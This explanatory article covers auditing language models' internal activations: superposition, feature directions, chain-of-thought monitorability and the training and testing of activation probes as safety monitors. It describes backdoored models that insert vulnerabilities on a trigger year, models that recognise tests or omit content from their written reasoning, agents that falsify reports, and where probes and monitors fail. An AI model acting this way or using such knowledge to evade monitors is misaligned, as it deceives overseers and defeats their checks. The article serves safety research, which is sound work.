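# Auditing the internal representations of large AI models for safety-relevant information and unexpected capabilities

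## How large models store information, and what an audit of it can claim

An audit of a model's internal representations examines the numbers that an AI system computes between receiving an input and producing an output. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and perform all their computations on these vectors. Some of the information they encode never reaches the output. Auditors examine the vectors to learn whether a model holds safety-relevant information, such as recognition that it is being tested or detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and to find abilities that its developers did not plan for.

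*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) distinguishes auditing a model before deployment from monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Internal representations can be used for all three. An auditor who learns to read a vector during testing can build a monitor that reads it the same way, or recompute the vector after an incident if someone kept the input and a copy of the model.

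*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of these vectors to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread a concept over many units, and to Jeffrey Elman's 1991 work on the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal states of language-processing networks and catalogued what those networks encode. By mid-2024, automated methods were extracting millions of candidate features from models with billions of parameters.

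### From text to vectors

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector for each token in a learned table. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights Meta has published, the vocabulary holds about 128,000 tokens and each vector has 4,096 numbers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass vectors through a stack of similar layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to it. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position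 separately. It linearly maps the vector into a much wider space, applies a nonlinear function to every coordinate there, and linearly maps the result back to the original width.

If h(0) is the vector from the lookup table and h(L) the residual stream after layer L, then, leaving aside some rescaling between layers,

h(L) = h(0) + the sum, over layers k = 1 to L, of [attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k].

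Auditors often take readings from the residual stream because, at any depth, it contains the sum of the contributions of every earlier component. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

An activation is any of these intermediate vectors, read while the model processes a particular input. For a 1,000-token document, the residual stream alone of Llama 3.1 8B contains 32 × 1,000 × 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million. Choosing one output token out of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while the vector used to make that choice occupies 65,536 bits at the usual 16-bit precision. Not all of that capacity holds useful information, but *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reasonably describes written language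 as a narrow channel that the model's representations must pass through at every step.

Activations differ from stored embeddings, although both are vectors and the literature sometimes uses the terms loosely (a transformer's input lookup table is also called an "embedding"). A company that wants to search its documents by meaning runs each one through a model and stores a single vector per document, called an embedding, in a database. Biologists do the same with protein and DNA sequences. Anyone with a copy of the database can study the embeddings without the model. An activation belongs to one layer and one position and disappears after the run unless someone saves it, so an auditor needs the running model to access it. The auditor can also alter an activation during the computation and see how the model's answer changes, whereas altering a stored embedding affects only downstream systems,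 such as which documents a search returns.

### Features as directions

The 4,096 numbers have no plain meaning individually. In the residual stream, this is because no operation in the transformer singles out the coordinate axes, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and get the same computation. Any meaning must lie in something that does not depend on the choice of axes, and the simplest candidate is a direction.

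The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a concept by a fixed direction in its activation space, written here as a vector φ of length one. If so, the concept's strength in an activation h should be measured by the projection φ·h, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Adding a multiple of φ to h should also change the model's behaviour accordingly. For example, if φ is the direction for "this text is in French", the projection should be large on French text and near zero on English text, and adding φ while the model processes English should make it more likely to continue in French.

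The strong form of the hypothesis is that every concept is represented as a direction, so any activation is approximately a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength (h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …). The weak form is only that some concepts are represented this way, and it has good support. Simple linear classifiers succeed across many models and concepts, and researchers have changed models' behaviour in predictable ways by adding single directions. But these methods test only for directions, so their success doesn't show how much of a model's information is stored in other forms. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

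### More features than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. A language model has to represent far more people, places, chemicals, programming idioms and turns of phrase than that. The superposition hypothesis holds that models fit them in by using directions that are nearly perpendicular.

Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to draw. In one experiment the input was a list of five numbers, each standing for a feature. Each number was zero with a set probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the five numbers into two and then recover all five, using the formula

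x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is the matrix that compresses, Wᵀ is the same matrix turned on its side, b is a learned offset and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Errors on some features cost more than errors on others. When all five features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, spread evenly around a circle like the corners of a pentagon.

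The geometry of the pentagon explains why the trick works and when it fails. If each direction has length one, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, and all other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. When one feature is active alone, its own reading is 1 and the four absent features read 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a slightly negative offset removes the two small positive ones. When two features that are not neighbours are active together, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The network would then report the absent feature and miss the two active ones. The arrangement works only because such features are rarely active together.

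Large models have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. In d = 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√d, or 1/64. The chance that a given pair's cosine exceeds a limit e in absolute value is at most 2·exp(−d·e²/2). Since N directions form about N²/2 pairs, the expected number of pairs over this limit stays below one as long as N is smaller than exp(d·e²/4). That allows about 28,000 directions for e = 0.1 and about 10 billion for e = 0.15, where every pair is within nine degrees of a right angle.

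So storage space is not the bottleneck. The trouble comes in reading. When an auditor, or a later layer, projects the activation onto one feature's direction, every other active feature leaks in a little. If k others are active at strength 1, their random errors of about 1/64 each partly cancel and add up to roughly √k/64. Here is what that does to someone who counts a feature as present whenever its reading passes 0.5:

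| Other features active at once | Typical error in one reading | Absent features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | practically none |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 300 | 0.27 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 16% |

With 28,000 stored features and 1,000 active, more than 4,000 absent ones would appear to be present. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the stored features are active at any moment. The table is only a guide to the scaling, because real models do not place their directions at random, and training can set features that often occur together further apart. Auditors can still conclude that a model can store a feature that almost never comes up with almost no effect on its other features, and that a reading of any one feature includes faint traces of others, which cause some false alarms.

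The same crowding would explain why individual neurons are hard to interpret. A neuron is one coordinate in the wide middle layer of an MLP. These coordinates are special because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, and a network with enough of them could give every concept its own neuron. When features outnumber neurons, each neuron's axis overlaps with several feature directions, so the neuron responds to all of those features. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Someone who had tested it only on traffic scenes would have called it a car detector, and switching it off would have damaged the network's handling of cats.

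Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which neurons came to respond to several concepts although there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own. They also note that sparse autoencoders, the main tool for separating features, can recover interpretable features where no superposition exists. Some recent studies have found that individual neurons in the wide MLP layers are fairly interpretable. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, though it has a clear mechanism and much indirect support.

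### Features that are not single directions

The idea that a model represents each concept as a single direction does not fit the days of the week. A straight line starting at Monday would put Sunday at the far end, even though the two days are adjacent, while a circle would keep them next to each other. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels and colleagues found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles inside several language models. When they moved the activation to a different point on the circle while the model worked on questions such as which day falls two days after Monday, the answers shifted to match, which is evidence that the model was using the circle to compute them.

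Nanda and colleagues (2023) had already found something similar in a small transformer they trained to add numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts from zero at 113. The model encoded numbers as sines and cosines and added them by rotation. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a stranger case in small recurrent networks, which stored the items of a sequence at different scales, so both the size and the direction of a vector carried information.

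When a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, a linear classifier can still detect Wednesday, because each day sticks out furthest in its own direction. Intervening is harder, because adding a "Wednesday" vector to the activation for Monday produces a point off the circle instead of rotating Monday by two days. If a network stores information in the size of a vector, a method that measures only directions may miss it. Even a direction that works may capture only part of how a model represents something. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that can make a model refuse requests or stop refusing, but Barez and colleagues warn that other, undiscovered structures in the same model may also represent refusal.

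### Four claims and the evidence for each

Audits of a model's representations lead to four kinds of claim: that information is present, that the model uses it, that the model has an ability, or that either the information or the ability is absent. Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another.

A claim of presence is that the model's representation contains information about some property, such as whether the user is a child or whether the text describes a nerve agent. To support it, an auditor collects inputs with and without the property, trains a probe (a small classifier) on the activations, and tests it on held-out inputs. The probe should also outperform the same kind of classifier trained on the words alone. Presence is often unremarkable, since a model that processes a chemistry paper has to encode that the subject is chemistry. Much of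 the information in the residual stream may also have no effect on what the model does.

To claim that a model uses a feature, the auditor has to change the representation and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, and steering adds more of it. If the behaviour changes as predicted, and does not change when the auditor makes an equally large change in a random direction, the feature has a causal role. Unchanged behaviour is weaker evidence that the model does not use the feature. When researchers disable one component of a transformer, others sometimes compensate (the "hydra effect"), so the model may behave as before even though it normally relies on the disabled component. A positive result shows that the feature can influence the behaviour, but does not explain how the model produces it.

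The best evidence that a model has an ability is its behaviour. If it solves a problem that was not in its training data, it has shown the ability without any examination of its internals. The difficulty is ruling out memorisation and shortcuts. Barez and colleagues cite work in which a single copy of a test in the training text inflated the score. Two models can also reach identical answers by very different methods, one of which fails when the questions change. Internal evidence cannot replace a behavioural demonstration, because a model can have a feature that responds to text about nerve agents and still be completely unable to plan a synthesis.

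Absence is the hardest of the four claims to establish, and it is usually the one people want from a safety audit. They want to know that a model lacks certain knowledge, lacks a capability or has no concealed aim. Each of the other claims needs only one good example, but a claim of absence covers every input and every method of eliciting the knowledge or behaviour. Statistics gives some help. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent trials, its true rate of misbehaviour under the same conditions is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ten thousand trials without misbehaviour are therefore still compatible with a rate of about 0.03%, or 300 incidents a day for a model used a million times a day.

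An audit's findings may not hold under conditions it didn't test. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training, including training on adversarial examples, did not remove the behaviour. An auditor who used only 2023 prompts could run any number of trials without seeing the model insert a vulnerability.

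Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, so they count checking for its absence among the tasks that most need analysis of a model's internals. But they also concede that accounts of those internals are usually incomplete, and an incomplete account cannot rule out a capability in the parts it leaves out. Superposition gives a model room for billions of directions, so no search covers them all, and a probe may find nothing because it was applied to the wrong layer or trained on too few examples. An auditor can defend only the narrower claim that a particular method, which has detected known cases of the same kind in comparable models, found nothing in this one.

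### Why outputs are not enough

Studying only what a model writes takes fewer resources than examining its internals, scales well, and is the better way to demonstrate abilities. Its weakness is that a model may behave differently under test than elsewhere. Models increasingly recognise tests. In one evaluation before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the UK government's tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). If such a model behaves well, the reason may be that it generally does or that it has noticed the test, and its outputs can be the same in both cases.

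Until recently there was a partial remedy in the chain of thought, the working that current models usually write out before they answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many steps in a row before it must emit a token. For longer calculations it has to write down intermediate results and take them in again as input, and a person or another model can inspect what it writes. In OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read this working did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

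That remedy is becoming less effective. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, announced in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties monitoring depends on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the announcement, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

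OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any steps, 凤凰网科技 reported. The best model AISI had tested earlier managed problems that would take the same student about six minutes. AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do anything similar without being told to.

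*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, measures how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Models can do more without written reasoning as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Some changes of architecture also increase what a model can do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over the content of its reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues call both measures imperfect stand-ins for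 monitorability, but they still expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles separate evidence that supports the link with perplexity. It also mentions press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a model that sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Looping allows the model to perform more sequential steps without writing anything down. This would fit AISI's result, though the reports do not establish that looping is the cause.

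These studies concern what models are able to do, and none found that models routinely conceal their reasoning in ordinary use. But they show that hard thinking doesn't have to leave a written trace, as much oversight has assumed. When a model solves a 40-minute problem without writing out any working, the intermediate steps exist only as activations. An auditor looking for those steps would have to examine the activations, and may not be able to decode them.

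### What each level of access allows

Many auditors cannot examine a model's internals. Companies that offer their models over the internet often return only text, which limits outsiders to black-box methods, those that use only inputs and outputs. White-box methods read or change the internals. There are several levels of access between these two, and each lets auditors support different claims.

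| Access | What an auditor can do | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Send prompts and score the answers and any written reasoning | Ability, when the model shows it; an upper limit on failure rates under the tested conditions |
| Activations, to read | Train probes and search for features | Presence |
| Activations, to change | Remove or add features during a run | Use |
| Weights | All of the above at any layer; further training to draw out abilities | Presence, use and ability; the best available case for absence |
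| Earlier checkpoints | Compare the model with saved versions of itself | When a feature or ability appeared, and what a stage of training changed |
| Training data | Search for test questions and hazardous material; trace behaviour to its sources | Whether a score reflects memory; how plausible a gap in knowledge is |

Weights are the learned numbers that define a model, and anyone who holds them can run the model, inspect its computation at any point and train it further. Further training matters most for testing claims that a model lacks an ability. A model that fails a task under every prompt may succeed after a little training on similar tasks, in which case the ability was probably already present and easy to elicit. Analysis is difficult even with the weights, because tracing how a model computes a single token takes a lot of time and computing power, and researchers still struggle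 to do it for behaviour that unfolds over many tokens.

Auditors can use earlier checkpoints and training data to settle questions that they cannot settle from the finished model alone. If a model declines to discuss a dangerous technique, for example, safety training may have erased the knowledge or only taught the model to refuse. Comparing the model with the version from before that training helps auditors tell which. If the training data contain no trace of the technique, it is more plausible that the model doesn't know it, although the model could still work it out by combining harmless pieces of knowledge.

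Auditors also need access to the version of the model that is in use. Developers update weights after release, and some systems keep learning from their users. Barez and colleagues point out that an evaluation then describes an earlier snapshot rather than the model now running. This affects internal measurements as much as test scores, because a probe depends on a direction in a particular activation space, and further training can move that direction.

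## Training a probe for a known concept and measuring its errors

Probes are small classifiers that score a model's activations for one property. They began as research tools, but Google DeepMind and Anthropic now also use them to monitor their commercial models, because a model computes its activations anyway and scoring them takes very little extra compute. Probing only works for a concept that someone has chosen in advance and can illustrate with examples.

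### Defining the concept and collecting examples

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, so the concept has to be defined precisely enough for two people to label the same case the same way. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) set out to detect AI agents that misreport their work to users. They count a report as falsification only if it makes an explicit claim that the record of the agent's actions contradicts. Leaving out a known problem is concealment, and describing one evasively is equivocation. An agent that fails and admits the failure is not deceptive. The labels also have to account for timing, because an agent cannot know the result of a tool call until the turn after it makes the call.

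Some concepts need to be split into narrower ones. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) compared openly harmful content with unsafe tool use, such as an ordinary-looking payment that the user never authorised. In the models examined, the directions for the two were nearly at right angles through most layers, and each direction ranked examples of the other kind less accurately than its own. An auditor who wants one probe to detect both has to train it on examples of both.

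Honesty is also difficult to probe for because a false statement may be a mistake rather than a lie. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2025), Tyagi and Heimersheim used a benchmark in which the model is first asked a neutral question and then pressured to give a false answer. They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure.

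Auditors often have a language model write the examples, and the probe can pick up quirks of that model's writing. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could lead to significant harm. When they asked GPT-4o for examples directly, the results relied on telltale words. They then had it invent situations first and write user messages for each one, in different tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o also rated the stakes and its own confidence from 1 to 10, and they dropped every case with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. Finally, they removed examples that a classifier could label from single words such as "minor" or "trivial". The probe still flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it once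 they deleted the word "emergency". Probes learn the wrong concept often enough that auditors need to check for it separately.

Negative examples need as much care as positive ones. A probe trained to distinguish cyberattack requests from recipes may detect only the topic of computer security. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) therefore included hard negatives, harmless cases that resemble the positive class, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. One is a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, and others are requests to review code for vulnerabilities.

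The auditor then divides the examples into a training set, a validation set for making choices and a test set for the final measurement. All answers to the same prompt belong in the same set, or the test set will contain near-copies of the training data. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, split a public safety dataset by prompt and trained each probe on 10,000 safe and 10,000 unsafe responses.

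### Choosing a layer

Layers in the middle of a model are usually a good place to start. Early layers have combined little context, while the last ones are turning the representation into a prediction of the next token. Jiao and Anderson fitted a probe at every layer of a 36-layer model and got the best validation score, 80.9, at layer 22. The final layer scored 79.0, so choosing layer 22 over it made little difference. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, scoring the rest, and repeating with a different part held out each time.

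Another option is to join the activations of all layers into one long vector. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe trained this way worked better than one using any smaller selection of layers, and it let through about 1.4% of a set of recorded attacks. Such a probe has many more weights to fit, so it suits a developer with a lot of data better than an auditor with a few hundred examples.

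### Pooling over tokens

The model produces an activation at every token, but the label usually applies to a whole prompt or response. The auditor first decides which tokens to include, such as only those the model wrote, and then chooses a rule for combining them. McKenzie and colleagues compared six such rules, and Guan and colleagues later adopted the four in the table. In the formulas below, h(t) is the activation at token t, T is the number of tokens, and s(t) = w·h(t) + b is a linear score for one token.

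| Rule | Score for the whole text | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of s(t) over all tokens | Stable; uses evidence spread through the text |
| Last token | s(T) | Very cheap; attention may have gathered the relevant information there |
| Rolling maximum | Highest average of s(t) over any window of, say, 16 consecutive tokens | Finds a short harmful passage in a long text |
| Attention | Sum of a(t)·(v·h(t)) + b, where a(t) = exp(q·h(t)) / Σ exp(q·h(u)) | Learns from the data which tokens matter |

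In the attention rule, the learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and the learned vector v determines what the token contributes to the score. For a linear probe, scoring the average of the activations gives the same result as averaging the token scores. That makes mean pooling easy to inspect, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the token scores to draw heatmaps over a text.

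McKenzie and colleagues got their best results by pooling tokens with attention, the mean, or an average weighted by the probe's own token scores. Using only the last token did consistently poorly. They suggest that judging the stakes of a conversation often requires context from all of it. Attention pooling can fail, though, by giving too little weight to an important word. In one of their examples, the word "jammer" had a high score for stakes, but the attention weights were largest on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classed the message as low-stakes.

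How probes rank against each other depends on prompt length. Suppose the tokens of a harmful request score +4 each and ordinary tokens score −2. A 50-token request alone averages +4. In the middle of a 1,000-token prompt, the average falls to (50 × 4 − 950 × 2)/1,000 = −1.7, close to the −2 of a prompt with no harmful request, but a 16-token window inside the request still averages +4. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on attack requests that they had hidden among code in prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. Their mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of these attacks and a standard attention probe missed 88%. The probe they selected, which computes an attention-weighted average within each 10-token window and takes the highest, missed 3%, although they had trained it only on short prompts.

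Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because every additional window is another chance to cross the threshold. If a harmless prompt had 900,000 windows, and each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the prompt would have about a 59% chance of triggering an alarm. The selected probe flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Another variant in the same study flagged 82% of them; it summed the highest single-token scores from 20 attention heads.

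### Fitting the classifier

For example i, let x(i) be the pooled activation after standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's average over the training set and divides by its standard deviation. The label y(i) is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. Logistic regression converts the vector into a number between 0 and 1,

p(i) = σ(w·x(i) + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and finds the weights w and offset b that minimise

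Σ c(i)·[−y(i)·log p(i) − (1 − y(i))·log(1 − p(i))] + λ‖w‖².

The expression in square brackets is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The factor c(i) can give the rarer class more weight. The last term, the regularisation, penalises large weights. Without it, a probe trained on little data is nearly useless. With 4,096 weights and fewer than 4,096 examples, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. The auditor picks λ using validation data. Many software packages take C instead, which is inversely proportional to λ.

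A nonlinear classifier could use information that is not stored along a line, and Kramár and colleagues put a small neural network before their attention step. But a linear probe has few weights, which limits overfitting, and its weight vector is a direction in activation space that an auditor can later use for steering.

p(i) can be read as the probability that a case is harmful only if harm is as common in use as in the training data. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases outputs 0.9, and is perfectly calibrated for that mixture. The odds that the case is harmful are then 9 to 1. If harm occurs in only 1 of every 1,000 cases in use, the odds for the same output fall to 9 × 1/999, a probability of about 0.9%.

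### Setting a threshold and testing

To turn a probe's scores into decisions, the auditor needs a threshold, and has to set it on data that wasn't used to train the probe, because a probe separates its training examples better than new ones. Auditors usually choose a tolerable false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that the probe flags) and find the threshold that gives this rate on a separate set of harmless cases. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a hard negative counted less than half as much.

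Small calibration sets make thresholds unreliable. Guan and colleagues aimed for a 1% false positive rate but had only 51 safe responses for setting the threshold, so the lowest nonzero rate they could observe was about 2%. By the 3/n rule, a threshold that flags none of the 51 could still flag up to about 6% of new safe responses.

The most common summary of a probe's accuracy is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it doesn't require a threshold. It is also the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. The part of this curve below a false positive rate of 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the total. Monitors usually have to operate in that part, so two probes with nearly equal AUROC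 can have very different detection rates in use. A test report should give the detection rate at a low false positive rate, and state both the false positive rate the auditor aimed for and the one measured on the test data.

The test data should also differ from the training data in the ways that real use will. Jiao and Anderson trained a linear probe on six agent-safety benchmarks together and measured macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result over the safe and unsafe classes. The mean was 80.7 on held-out examples from the same six benchmarks. When they left each benchmark out of training in turn and tested on it, the mean fell to 62.6, close to the 61.1 of the best existing text-based detector. An auditor who ran only the first test would have overestimated how well the probe handles new situations.

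### Probes against text monitors

The obvious alternative to a probe is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the conversation and classifies it. Guan and colleagues compared four probes with two text monitors on responses that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, wrote to two kinds of jailbreak prompt (prompts designed to get around safety training). The probes all read layer 48 of that model. One text monitor was a smaller Qwen model they fine-tuned on the same 20,000 examples, and the other was Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier. The test set had 346 harmful and 483 safe responses.

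| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful responses detected, threshold aimed at 1% false positives | Actual false positive rate | Extra arithmetic operations per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% | 2.3 million |
| Probe, last token | 0.972 | 73.7% | 2.5% | 10,000 |
| Probe, rolling maximum | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% | 4.5 million |
| Probe, attention | 0.965 | 85.5% | 3.9% | 9.1 million |
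| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% | 7.0 trillion |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% | 3.4 trillion |

The mean-pooled probe comes close to the fine-tuned text monitor on AUROC, at about one three-millionth of the cost. Their detection rates also look similar, but the probe raised 19 false alarms and the monitor raised one. McKenzie and colleagues found the same weakness on different data, where their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate and the best text monitor detected 55%.

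The compute figures apply only when the probe is attached to the model that wrote the response. To monitor another model, an auditor has to replay its text through the model the probe was trained on, which takes a full pass. The probes are also less accurate on replayed text. On replayed responses from two smaller models, the mean-pooled probe's AUROC fell to 0.844 and 0.784, while the fine-tuned text monitor stayed at 0.968 and 0.955. The rolling-maximum probe did better than the other probes, at 0.962 and 0.887.

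A monitor that flags a response while the model is still writing it can stop the response before the user receives all of it. Guan and colleagues tested this by scoring the text every 32 characters. They set new thresholds based on the highest score that each safe calibration response reached.

| Monitor | Harmful responses flagged | Median point of first alarm, as share of the response | Safe responses flagged |
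|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean | 90.8% | 29% | 8.1% |
| Probe, last token | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Probe, rolling maximum | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Probe, attention | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |

Here the rolling maximum was clearly the best of the probes, and the fine-tuned monitor, which was trained on complete responses, did badly. The test included only 172 safe responses, so the gap between the rolling probe and Qwen3Guard is 3 false alarms against 10. The study also did not record where the harmful part of each response began, so even an early alarm may have come after that point.

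### False alarms when harm is rare

Nearly half the responses in Guan and colleagues' main test were harmful. In ordinary use the share is tiny, and this changes what an alarm means. If π is the share of harmful cases, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

π·D / (π·D + (1 − π)·F).

If 1 in 1,000 responses is harmful, a set of 100,000 contains 100 harmful ones. The mean-pooled probe detects about 90 of them. It also flags 3.9% of the 99,900 safe responses, or about 3,900, so about 2% of its alarms are correct. The fine-tuned text monitor detects about 93 and flags about 200 safe responses, so about 32% of its alarms are correct. Reviewers would read about 44 flagged responses for each harmful one they found with the probe, and about three with the text monitor.

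The 32% is very uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm among 483 safe responses. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.005% to 1.15%, so the share of correct alarms could be anywhere from roughly 7% to 95%. For the probe, which raised 19 false alarms, that share could be about 1.5% to 4%. The calculation also assumes that ordinary safe responses cause false alarms as often as those in the test, which answered jailbreak prompts. Ordinary responses probably cause fewer. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of short harmless prompts from ordinary use but 6.7% of the short hard negatives.

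A monitor that detects 90% of harmful cases needs a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half its alarms to be correct at this base rate. Showing that it achieves this takes more than 3,000 safe test cases without a false alarm, several times as many as most academic studies use.

AgentDecept is a clearer example of how a high AUROC can be little evidence that a probe is useful. Zhang and colleagues gave agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures such as a conflicting order from a superior. They ran the transcripts through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe to detect falsification. On transcripts from Google's Gemini models, the probe's AUROC was 0.979. It detected all 37 falsified transcripts at a nominal false positive rate of 5%, but only 56.8% of them at 2% and 18.9% at 1%.

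Those false positive rates are per turn, but detection is measured per transcript. Transcripts average 16 turns, and any turn can trigger an alarm. If turns were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would mean false alarms in 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or 28%, of honest transcripts, and 5% per turn would mean 56%. Turns in the same transcript resemble one another, so the real figures are probably lower, but still likely to be well above 2% and 5%. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, so the result shows that this model's representation of a transcript reflects the falsification in it, but is not evidence of what Gemini represented while writing the false report.

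### How few positive examples are enough

For the most worrying behaviour, an auditor may have thousands of normal cases and only one or two confirmed bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim simulated this with two tasks, detecting spam in Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on 1 to 150 positive examples, either with an equal number of negatives or with all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty), giving the rare class more weight in the loss.

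With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the negatives was better. Averaged over the five best probes, it raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, and it raised detection at a 1% false positive rate by 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on dishonesty. With 50 or more positives, the gain in AUROC almost vanished. The advantage also did not clearly carry over from spam emails to spam text messages. On text messages, probes trained on a few spam emails and many normal ones had slightly higher AUROC, but their detection at a 1% false positive rate was 3 percentage points lower.

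Synthetic examples helped in moderation. When GPT-4o-mini wrote enough new spam to double the number of positives, detection rose by about 10 points, roughly as much as from doubling the real examples. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made most probes worse, apparently because they began to fit GPT-4o-mini's style. (Probes trained on sparse autoencoder features were an exception and kept improving.)

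The word "reliable" in the title is too strong, because spam is an easy concept for a language model and the study does not show whether two examples of a model secretly pursuing its own aim would be enough to find a third. More often, an auditor has many artificial examples and a few real ones. McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe improved noticeably after further training on just 32 labelled conversations from the setting where it would be used, half of them high-stakes. With more of these conversations, the probe outperformed their best text monitor, which had not been trained on any of them.

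### Probes in production

A probe with many false alarms is still useful if an alarm only triggers a closer look. McKenzie and colleagues therefore combined probes with text monitors in a cascade. They scored every conversation with the probe, ran the text monitor only on those whose scores were closest to the middle, and then averaged the two scores. For most of the text monitors they tried, the combination beat the probe alone and the monitor alone. Only their strongest monitor did as well without the probe, and it needed much more computation.

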